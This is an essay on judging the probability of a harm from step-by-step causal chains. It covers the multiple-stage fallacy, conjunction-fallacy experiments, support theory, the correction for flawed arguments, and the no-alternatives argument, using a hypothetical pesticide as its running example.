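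His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* recounts that in August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination and described "six stages of doom" awaiting his campaign. A chance of about 52% of surviving each of the six stages gives 2% overall. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's later estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12 or 13% in early January.

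Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the spring primaries by how strong he looked in August. Surviving several stages would have shown that Trump was stronger than he looked, so his chances in the next stage should have been much better.

A jar of jelly beans shows the mistake of treating linked steps as independent. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because after one blue bean the rest are certain to be blue. Someone who multiplied 100 chances of one third together would get a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

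Elections are less tidy but work in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is 90% likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 10% likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at each. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 45%. Using 45% for every stage gives a less than 1% chance of surviving all six. The correct answer is nearly 6%, because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong and has an 83% chance of surviving the sixth. Yudkowsky adds that people rarely adjust this much for an event they only imagine, even if they would do so after it really happened.

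An error in a shared assumption can also affect the estimate for every stage that depends on it. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, by a rival forecaster, describes how commitment to the idea that the party decides who wins the nomination made it hard to accept polls that favoured Trump.

Still, the Trump forecast is weaker evidence against multiplying probabilities than it may seem. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver's team had compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, so a bad reference class may have contributed to the error. Silver himself blamed the lack of a statistical model, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing, "We made a big mistake." He thought a forecast of 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, according to an extract in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). He also pointed out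 that the nomination is only one event. Trump's win was 7.5 times as likely on a 15% forecast as on a 2% one, so it favours the higher figure, but it can't show that multiplication usually goes wrong.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can make people underestimate the probability of a long causal chain. Suppose the true probability of some claim is 90%, and someone divides it into 24 smaller claims that all have to be true. To get the right answer, they need to give the smaller claims an average probability of about 99.6%. Most people would feel reckless writing 99.6% 24 times. If they write a cautious 95% each time instead, the combined probability falls to 29%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-step chain more than an 11% chance, whatever the evidence.

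An alarmist could use the same trick to make a dam look dangerous, by listing 24 things that must all go right to keep it standing and giving each a 95% chance. Multiplying those chances makes the dam seem 71% likely to fail. So a long list of steps can make either harm or safety look unlikely, depending on which one is said to require every step.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could prevent a revival, given each a probability, and found the chance of success too low to justify signing up.

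He denies each charge. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. His figure for his cryonics company going bankrupt, for instance, assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered what success at the early steps would imply. A world able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers, so he thought it unlikely that simulating the person would cost too much. He had considered the alternative of reviving the body itself, but put its chance below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

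Kaufman concedes that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in the next version. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine a surprising series of events and fully absorb what one would learn from it, and he accepts this as a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

But he thinks people should keep making such estimates. Businesses routinely estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step on the way to a purchase, then multiply the results. He considers these estimates imperfect but much better than guessing the final figure directly. Listing the steps also counters the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Without such a list, a vivid story can seem more likely than one of its own parts, a mistake psychologists call the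 conjunction fallacy.

The business example only partly supports Kaufman. A shop can measure what share of the people who fill a basket go on to pay, and that figure is already conditional because it counts only people who reached the basket. The shop also finds out within days whether its overall estimate was right. The chance that a persistent pesticide will be banned in time can't be measured this way, because nobody can observe a thousand worlds in which it persisted in the soil and count how many banned it in time.

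*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) takes the opposite view, that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, though its author is only 75% confident that the post is largely correct. In 2016 Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, which is the right way to test it. Yudkowsky's two examples can't settle whether the method works, since one is a forecast that attracted attention because it failed, and the other concerns revivals that nobody has yet been able to attempt.

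Breaking a warning into steps also shows people where they disagree, even if the total probability is inaccurate. Two critics of the toxicologist might both estimate 2%, one because she thinks the chemical breaks down quickly and the other because he trusts governments to act. A soil test could change her mind but not his. Readers of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI can compare their doubts about its six premises in the same way.

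### Many routes to the same harm

The opposite error is to overestimate each of many routes and then add them up. Kaufman mentions someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, but also gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the two wars would only happen together, these answers imply that war is more than 50% likely. Asking about particular wars has raised the total without any new evidence.

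Suppose a harm has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2%. The chance of at least one happening is about 18%. Someone who thinks 2% sounds too dismissive and writes 10% for each will get 65%. People seldom do this calculation on paper. More often they say there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the listener is left feeling that one of them surely will.

Even with accurate estimates, adding the routes' chances gives too high a total, because it double-counts the cases in which two routes both happen. The right method for independent routes is to multiply their chances of failing and subtract the result from 100%. The toxicologist's five-step route has a 17% chance. If two more routes to ruined harvests had the same chance, perhaps one through pollinating insects and one through polluted irrigation water, adding the three would give 50%, but the correct figure is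 42%.

But these routes wouldn't be independent, since all three require farmers to adopt the pesticide. If adoption has a 70% chance, the total falls slightly, to 39%. If adoption has only a 30% chance, and the other steps are likely enough to keep each route at 17%, the total falls to 27%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 30%, because none of them can happen without the pesticide.

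A sceptic who has found one weak step should check whether every route to the harm depends on it, because the harm can still happen by a route that doesn't. An advocate with a long list of routes should check whether they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the calculation has taken the breakdown into steps for granted. It could be wrong, though, and the usual estimates leave that possibility out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for it with a formula that has the same form as Swinburne's. If X is the harm:

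P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

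The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on medical journals, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get doses right, 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.

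An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough, so the probability that it is sound is also the probability of a chain, though a short one.

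An argument that a technology is safe can also be a long chain of steps. Before physicists began colliding heavy atoms at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that the collisions would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times that estimate of the risk.

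Ord and colleagues add that Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case after the machine had been running for five years. The case didn't account for the fact that a destroyed Earth leaves no witnesses. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right that survivors can use their evidence in the ordinary way, the gap may not have been a flaw, and the example is less decisive than Ord and colleagues thought.

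The same worry arose over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might produce a black hole that would swallow Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) at a conference. If the argument behind that number had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a billion chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be about one in ten trillion. That is still tiny, but it is a thousand trillion trillion times 10⁻⁴⁰.

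The second half of the formula is more worrying the likelier disaster would be if the argument failed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows how likely that is. They show that the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% if people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They consider it overly bold to assume the chance is that low without further argument. But a physicist could fairly answer that most flaws in a safety paper, such as a slip in the arithmetic, would leave the danger as remote as before.

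Several independent arguments are much better than one, because the danger remains only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise a paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings for this approach. The two first argue that any black hole a collider produced should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays already shows that a charged black hole would do no damage. If it didn't keep its charge either, black holes able to consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

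Some readers worry that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, would still have to raise that estimate to about one in ten million.

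The formula lowers the probability of harm given by a very confident warning, just as it raises the probability given by a very confident reassurance. Suppose the toxicologist is 95% sure that harvests will fail. A reader who thinks her argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise give such a pesticide a 2% chance of ruining harvests, should put the probability of failure at about 58%. For the 17% chain, with a 70% chance that the argument is sound and the same 2%, the result is about 12%.

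Suppose the manufacturer multiplies the probabilities of the steps on its own list and reports a risk of one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked a route or treated connected steps as independent, and a 1% chance of ruined harvests in that case, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. The final figure can't be much smaller than the chance that the list is wrong multiplied by the chance of harm if it is. The same limit applies to a sceptic who gets a tiny probability by multiplying the probabilities of a dozen doubtful steps.

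In both cases, the probability of harm if the argument fails should come from evidence outside the argument, for example how often similar products have done such damage. Setting this probability to zero would treat a refuted warning as proof of safety. The track record of past warnings can help estimate how often arguments of this kind are sound, as long as nobody counts it twice.

### A checklist for writing a chain

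1. Write down the harm, its size and a deadline, and keep them fixed while estimating.
2. Word each step so that a stranger could later check whether it happened.
3. Cross out every step that the harm doesn't need.
4. Before estimating a step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have happened. Include what people would have learned by then and how they would have responded.
5. Mark the steps that depend on the same assumption. If one of them would more or less settle another, merge the two.
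6. Use 99% or 1% where the evidence supports it.
7. Estimate the chain again with half as many steps. If the answer changes a lot, it depends too much on how the story was divided.
8. List other routes to the harm and the steps they share, then combine the routes without simply adding them.
9. Write the opposing chain, with everything that would have to go right to avoid the harm. The two probabilities should add up to about 100%.
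10. Estimate the chance that the whole breakdown is wrong, and the probability of harm if it is.
11. Give each step a low and a high figure and carry both through to the end. Five steps at 60 to 80% each give anything from 8% to 33%, and the published estimate should show that range.

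## How people misjudge step-by-step stories

A chain calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities. For a new technology, nobody can measure most of them, so an assessor has to judge them, usually after hearing a story about how the harm would happen. Such stories can distort judgement. People tend to overrate a prediction when somebody adds a plausible cause to it, but they can underrate a link they already know about when somebody explains how it works.

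### Adding a cause to a prediction

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. The researchers asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

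This is the conjunction fallacy, which Kaufman gave as a reason for listing the steps of a story. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students judged how well each statement fit Linda, not how probable it was. The result suggests that people overestimate the probability of a description when an added detail fits, though Linda's case involves no cause and effect.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested a question closer to a causal story. They asked 115 undergraduates about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% judged it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a version given to 90 students, the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, and the error rate fell to 29%. Each fact was as probable as before, so the link between age and heart attacks probably caused much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that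 people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. An invasion would have been a good reason to suspend relations, but it was only one possible reason, so the second estimate should have been lower.

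This suggests that experts, too, believe causal stories too readily, but it doesn't show which of the two figures was wrong. The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale where 0.1% and 0.5% were neighbouring points, so the figures were roughly one step apart. Those who saw only the suspension may have failed to think of an invasion and put their figure too low. A similar question, put to 245 students, fits that explanation. On average, they put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%. The longer version reminded people of a cause they might have overlooked. A story can therefore help people correct an estimate of its ending that was too low, but they must then rate the ending at least as likely as the whole story.

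Adding a motive can also make a story seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Half of them considered whether he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. The other half considered whether he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. A warning about a dangerous product may likewise become more convincing, but less probable, when somebody adds that the manufacturer is hiding test results to protect its profits.

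Reassuring stories benefit from the same bias. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people think an outcome is more probable when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it can happen in many unlikely ways, even if the two are equally probable. "The company will test the product, inspectors will notice any problem, and engineers will fix it" is a series of likely steps. The plan could fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, so people may underestimate the chance that it will fail.

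### Whether people misread the question

The main criticism of these experiments is that respondents may understand the question differently from the experimenters. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" could reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't active in the movement. "Probable" can also mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech. On either reading, the popular answer about Linda isn't a mistake.

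Tversky and Kahneman tested whether misreading explained the error by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". On a nine-point scale, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, compared with 82% of 119 students who saw the original wording. Misreading may explain part of the effect, but not most of it. Training also helped. On the same scale, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

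The results from doctors are harder to explain as misreading. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the symptoms a patient was likely to have. In one problem, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank the combination of both symptoms as more likely than paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% made this error when both options were on the list. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have more than one of the symptoms. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked how they had read the options and answered said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms besides the one listed.

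One experiment used a betting game that avoided the words "probable" and "and". Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can never come up without the shorter one. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Few seem to have noticed that it contained the shorter one. When another 88 students saw an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument, so most people can follow the reasoning once somebody points it out.

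The forecasters' answers also hold up fairly well against the criticism. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none had a reason to read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion". They also gave percentages, so they were less likely to take "probable" to mean "plausible".

Recent evidence suggests that the effect is real but depends on the example. In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics published an experiment they had designed together to settle their disagreement. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. People again made the error about Linda, and the researchers found no evidence that ambiguous wording was responsible, but the effect did not appear for a second character, James.

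Money may also make people more careful. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports significantly fewer errors about Linda when participants had a small financial incentive, and concludes that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. But the dice game shows that a prize isn't always enough. Someone judging a warning about harm in thirty years won't soon be rewarded for being right, so their situation is closer to the unpaid experiments than to a market.

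### Learning how a cause works

More detail can also make people believe too little. In *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) showed participants data on how a cause and an effect were related. They then told some participants that follow-up research had found a direct link, and others that the cause worked through an intermediate step. The data were identical, but in all seven experiments people judged the link between cause and effect to be weaker when they knew about the step. Stephan and colleagues call this the paradox of knowing more.

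Suppose field trials show that a pesticide's residue stunts crops in 80% of fields, and biologists later discover that it does so by killing a soil fungus the crops need. The discovery doesn't change what happens in the fields, so the figure should stay at 80%. If the residue kills the fungus in 90% of fields and can't stunt crops any other way, then losing the fungus must stunt crops in about 89% of those fields, because the two figures have to multiply to 80%. Someone who treats the loss of the fungus as an extra condition might mistakenly multiply 80% by 90% and get 72%.

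Stephan and colleagues explain the effect by saying that people often mistake discovering a step that was always there for adding a new one. Adding a part to a machine may well give it another way to fail. But the soil didn't become more complicated when biologists looked at it more closely, and learning how smoke damages cells shouldn't make anyone less sure that smoking causes lung cancer.

This is consistent with the conjunction results because the added detail has a different role. The invasion of Poland was another event that had to happen, so including it could not raise the probability, yet the forecasters who saw the longer version gave a higher figure. Stephan and colleagues' participants had already seen the overall link in the data, and the intermediate step was part of that link. Learning about the step should not have changed their estimates, but it lowered them.

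The likely error therefore depends on what people have measured. Nobody has data on how often a new pesticide ruins the world's harvests, so a vivid account of that disaster will probably seem more likely than it is. But if field trials have measured the link between residue and stunted crops, an assessor should use the measured figure for that step. A sceptic who splits the step into six biochemical reactions and lowers the probability for each one is making the mistake that Stephan and colleagues describe.

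### Longer lists and missing branches

People also respond to how finely somebody divides a possibility. Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, explain this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different figures. If A and B are the only two possibilities:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

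Support is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of particular cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. In an invented example, "the pesticide ruins harvests" has a support of 1 and "harvests are fine" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of ruin is 10%. Unpacking can change this probability even if nobody learns anything new about the pesticide. Dividing ruin into damage through soil, insects and irrigation water might raise its support to 2 and its probability to 18%. Listing the many ways in which farming could cope might instead raise the other side's support to 15 and lower the probability of ruin to about 6%.

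The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed both effects, so people believe too strongly in whichever side has the more detailed list. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The theory predicts that people's probabilities for two opposite claims add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. As with the California earthquake, the shorter list may be the misleading one, since somebody who had forgotten about irrigation water may give a better estimate after seeing it on a list.

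Political experts also misjudge such stories. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to judge several possible futures for a country, such as Canada with or without Quebec, and to imagine in detail how each might come about. As they imagined more futures, they raised the probabilities until the total exceeded 100%, although only one of the futures could happen. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, reports that in his wider study of forecasting, open-minded and self-critical experts did better than dogmatic ones, who predicted too much change. But in the scenario exercises the open-minded experts were more prone to error, because they were more willing to take each new story seriously. These exercises suggest that people over-believe stories they have worked through in detail, even stories they doubted at first.

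A list can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams called fault trees, which sorted the possible reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as the battery and the fuel system. They varied the number of branches and the amount of detail, and compared people's judgements.

If the missing branches account for 40% of breakdowns, a careful reader should add 40 percentage points to "everything else", but people hardly noticed the omission. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail without splitting a branch had little effect.

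So people underestimate the probability of a harm that could happen by a route nobody has described. If a manufacturer's safety report deals only with damage through the soil, few readers will ask about insects. Likewise, a sceptic's single causal chain can look like a complete account of the danger. A catch-all category for other routes helps only if the assessor gives it enough probability, and these results suggest most people would give it too little. Kaufman's first estimate for cryonics, with its many "other" categories, is an exception.

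### Imagining a different outcome

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for one-sided judgement in 1984. They had students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this position tend to find fault with the study they dislike and end up more convinced of their original view. Telling the students to be as fair as possible did little to prevent this. They were more even-handed when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

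People seem to give too much weight to evidence for the story they already favour and too little to evidence against it. That story may be one of disaster or one of foolish panics that came to nothing. In either case, they can ask whether they would accept equally thin evidence for the other side.

Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more likely. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman ran three experiments in 1995 in which people explained how an event might turn out and then judged the probabilities. Explaining a second outcome as well reduced this bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. Somebody who has just explained how a pesticide could ruin harvests could therefore reduce the bias by explaining how it might cause a modest loss in a few regions, without having to argue that it is harmless. These experiments are further evidence that people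 believe a causal story too readily when it is the only one they have considered.

Tetlock's exercises show the risk in this remedy. Considering a second story can make an assessor less sure of the first, but considering five more can lead them to assign probabilities that add up to 150%.

### What an assessor can do

Before hearing or writing the story, an assessor should estimate the probability of the harm from the record of similar products. Suppose that record suggests a 2% chance that the pesticide will ruin the world's harvests, but the five-step chain, at 70% a step, gives 17%. Both figures can't be right, because the chain is only one way the pesticide could ruin harvests, so the total probability must be at least as high as the chain's. Either the record is a poor guide to this product or the story makes some steps seem too likely. Averaging the two figures would hide the conflict,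 but looking for its cause may show which step to doubt.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them could have noticed the inconsistency. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the experiment, concludes that they should have been wary of the word "and". An assessor can create the missing comparison by deleting the clauses of a story one at a time and estimating the probability of what is left. Deleting a clause can't make a story less probable, so if the estimate falls, the clause was making the story more persuasive without making it more probable. Thinking in whole numbers, such as how many of 100 similar products would do the damage, also makes this error less common.

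The assessor should then write down every way the story could end and make the probabilities add up to 100%. For the pesticide chain, the endings are:

| How the story ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| Farmers in most countries don't adopt the pesticide | 30% |
| They adopt it, but it doesn't persist in the soil | 21% |
| It persists, but doesn't stunt crops | 15% |
| It stunts crops, but governments ban it in time | 10% |
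| Governments don't ban it in time, but farmers make up the loss | 7% |
| Harvests fail | 17% |

These figures add up to 100% because they all come from the same five steps. Somebody who judged each ending separately might give them 40%, 30%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 30%, a total of 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 brings the total back to 100% and puts the failure of harvests at 20%. But this keeps the proportions between the endings, so if the disaster got too high a figure because it was more vivid than the rest, it will still be too high relative to them. It is better to go back to the separate judgements and ask which ones are too high.

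The table covers only one route, so the assessor still has to add the others. Before listing them, it is best to choose a figure for routes that nobody has described, because a finished list makes it hard to see what is missing.

A second judge who hasn't read the story can show how much it affected the first judge's estimate. The second judge should see the exact harm, its size, the deadline and the measured evidence, such as the field trials, but not the account that connects them. If the first judge says 17% and the second says 2%, they can compare reasons. The second may have missed a real route to the harm and should then raise the estimate, or the first may have given a higher estimate because the story was well told.

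Discussion seems to help. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, errors on the Linda problem fell dramatically when people could consult each other, and groups of three did considerably better than pairs. But those groups were looking for a logical error, which one person can point out to the others. Everyone in a group might believe a persuasive story, so the second judge should write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

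## When a counter-scenario should lower confidence

People often answer a warning by describing how things could turn out well. If a toxicologist warns that a new pesticide could ruin the world's harvests, someone may describe a future in which farmers everywhere spray it and nobody goes hungry. That future may be plausible, but if she put the chance of ruin at 17%, she already thought harvests would probably survive, and hearing one way they could survive may tell her nothing new. Whether a counter-scenario should lower her estimate depends on what it denies and whether she had already allowed for it.

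### Four ways to answer a warning

A counter-scenario can block a step that the harm depends on. A soil scientist might argue that common bacteria will soon evolve to digest the residue. If this halves the chance that the pesticide persists in the soil, from 70% to 35%, it also halves the probability of the five-step chain, from 17% to about 8%. Routes that don't depend on persistence, such as the one through pollinating insects, are as likely as before. If the toxicologist chose 70% rather than 95% because she had already accounted for those bacteria, the chain should stay at 17%.

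Another kind of counter-scenario describes a different outcome without showing that any step in the argument is unlikely. For example, crops might suffer in wet regions and bread might cost more for a few years, but harvests never fail. This outcome and ruin can't both happen, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%. But giving this outcome some probability doesn't necessarily mean lowering the probability of ruin.

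Sometimes a critic offers another explanation for the evidence. Suppose crops did badly in sprayed fields, and the toxicologist gave this result a likelihood ratio of 10, which raised her estimate from 2% to 17%. A critic points out that farmers mostly spray the fields with the worst pests, where crops would do badly anyway. Poor crops are then almost as likely if the pesticide is harmless as if it is dangerous. If the ratio falls to 2, her estimate falls to about 4%. Even a ratio of 1 would only return it to 2%, because the critic has removed a reason for alarm without giving evidence of safety.

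Finally, the technology might prevent a harm as bad as the one it might cause. If a crop fungus had a 5% chance of ruining the world's harvests, for example, the pesticide would cut that to 1%. This wouldn't change the chance that the pesticide itself ruins them, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it. Using the pesticide would lower the total risk from 5% to about 3% if its own risk is 2%, but raise the total to about 18% if its own risk is 17%. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) writes in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that artificial intelligence can help with other threats to humanity's existence, but he gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether the help would outweigh the danger.

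### Where the probability comes from

The effect of a newly described outcome depends mostly on the size of the assessor's catch-all.

Suppose an assessor gives ruined harvests 40% and a modest loss 30%, and keeps the other 30% as a catch-all for outcomes she hasn't described. A colleague then suggests that plant breeders will produce crops that tolerate the residue. The assessor hadn't thought of this and finds it half as plausible as ruin, so she gives it 20%. The catch-all already covered this outcome, so the 20% comes out of it and ruin stays at 40%.

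A second assessor gives ruin 60% and a modest loss 35%, which leaves 5% for a catch-all. He also finds the plant-breeder scenario half as plausible as ruin, so he should give it 30%, but that brings the total to 130%. Dividing each of the four figures by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% and lowers ruin to about 46%.

| Outcome | First assessor, before | After | Second assessor, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
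| Ruined harvests | 40% | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| Modest loss | 30% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Tolerant crops | – | 20% | – | 23% |
| Catch-all | 30% | 10% | 5% | 4% |

Neither assessor has learned anything about the pesticide, but the second has learned that his list was much less complete than he thought. The fall of 14 percentage points corrects that mistake, because he would have given ruin less than 60% at the start if he had thought of the plant breeders.

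The second assessor's correction probably doesn't go far enough. Rescaling cut his catch-all from 5% to 4%, which is hard to defend when he had just overlooked an outcome he now puts at 23%. If he gives undescribed outcomes as much weight as the plant breeders, he has to rescale 60, 35, 30 and 30, and ruin falls to about 39%. The first assessor has only 10% left in her catch-all, so another story as plausible as the last one would force her to lower her figure for ruin too. The fault-tree experiments suggest that most people's catch-alls are closer in size to his than to hers.

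A large catch-all is no reason for optimism, because it can also contain routes to the harm that nobody has described. If the colleague had instead noticed that the residue could reach irrigation water, and this route to ruin also warranted a probability of 20%, the first assessor's total for ruin would rise from 40% to 60%.

### When nobody can find an alternative

People who give warnings sometimes argue that they are more likely to be right because many clever people have looked for a good outcome and nobody has found one. Scientists use similar reasoning when they trust a theory partly because long searches have produced no rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failing to find a rival can be evidence for the theory.

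They call a theory empirically adequate if it agrees with all past and future observations. Let T be the claim that a theory is adequate, and F the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. The proof shows that

P(T given F) > P(T)

F doesn't bear on T directly. It is evidence about how many alternatives exist, and that number affects how likely scientists are to have found an adequate theory. The proof needs five assumptions:

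1. For someone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failed search would be no further evidence about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the scientists' cleverness and resources, is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
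5. At least two different numbers of alternatives are possible, and the smaller one makes both a failed search and an adequate theory more likely than the larger one does.

The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as that person isn't certain of it.

When a search finds no rivals to an explanation, how much confidence should rise matters more than the fact that it should rise, and an invented example shows how much the increase can vary. Suppose biologists explain poor crops by saying that a residue kills a soil fungus. They think it equally likely that this explanation has no serious rivals or that it has several. With no rivals, it is 90% likely to be adequate, and with several, 30%, so their initial confidence in it is 60%. If several rivals exist, a year's search has a 40% chance of missing them all. Finding none then raises their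 confidence to 73%. But if soil is so poorly understood that the search would miss them all 95% of the time, finding none raises it only to 61%.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search for alternatives also supports the idea that the question is too hard for present science, and may support it more than it supports the theory. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) questions the separate assumption that the question's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, and proves a more general version of the theorem.

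Finding a serious rival has to lower the probability if failing to find one raises it. In the example, finding one shows that several exist, and the biologists' estimate falls from 60% to 30%. The same goes for a warning that relies on the absence of other outcomes. If a few people can describe five plausible ways for the harvests to survive in an afternoon, nobody had searched properly, and there are probably more. The assessor should then lower the estimate for ruin and raise the one for the catch-all.

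The five have to be real alternatives. Dawid and colleagues require a rival theory to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions, and they don't count a change in one parameter as a new theory. By that standard, ten stories in which governments ban the pesticide in ten different years count as one alternative. A story in which the residue never affects crops isn't an alternative if field trials have shown that it does.

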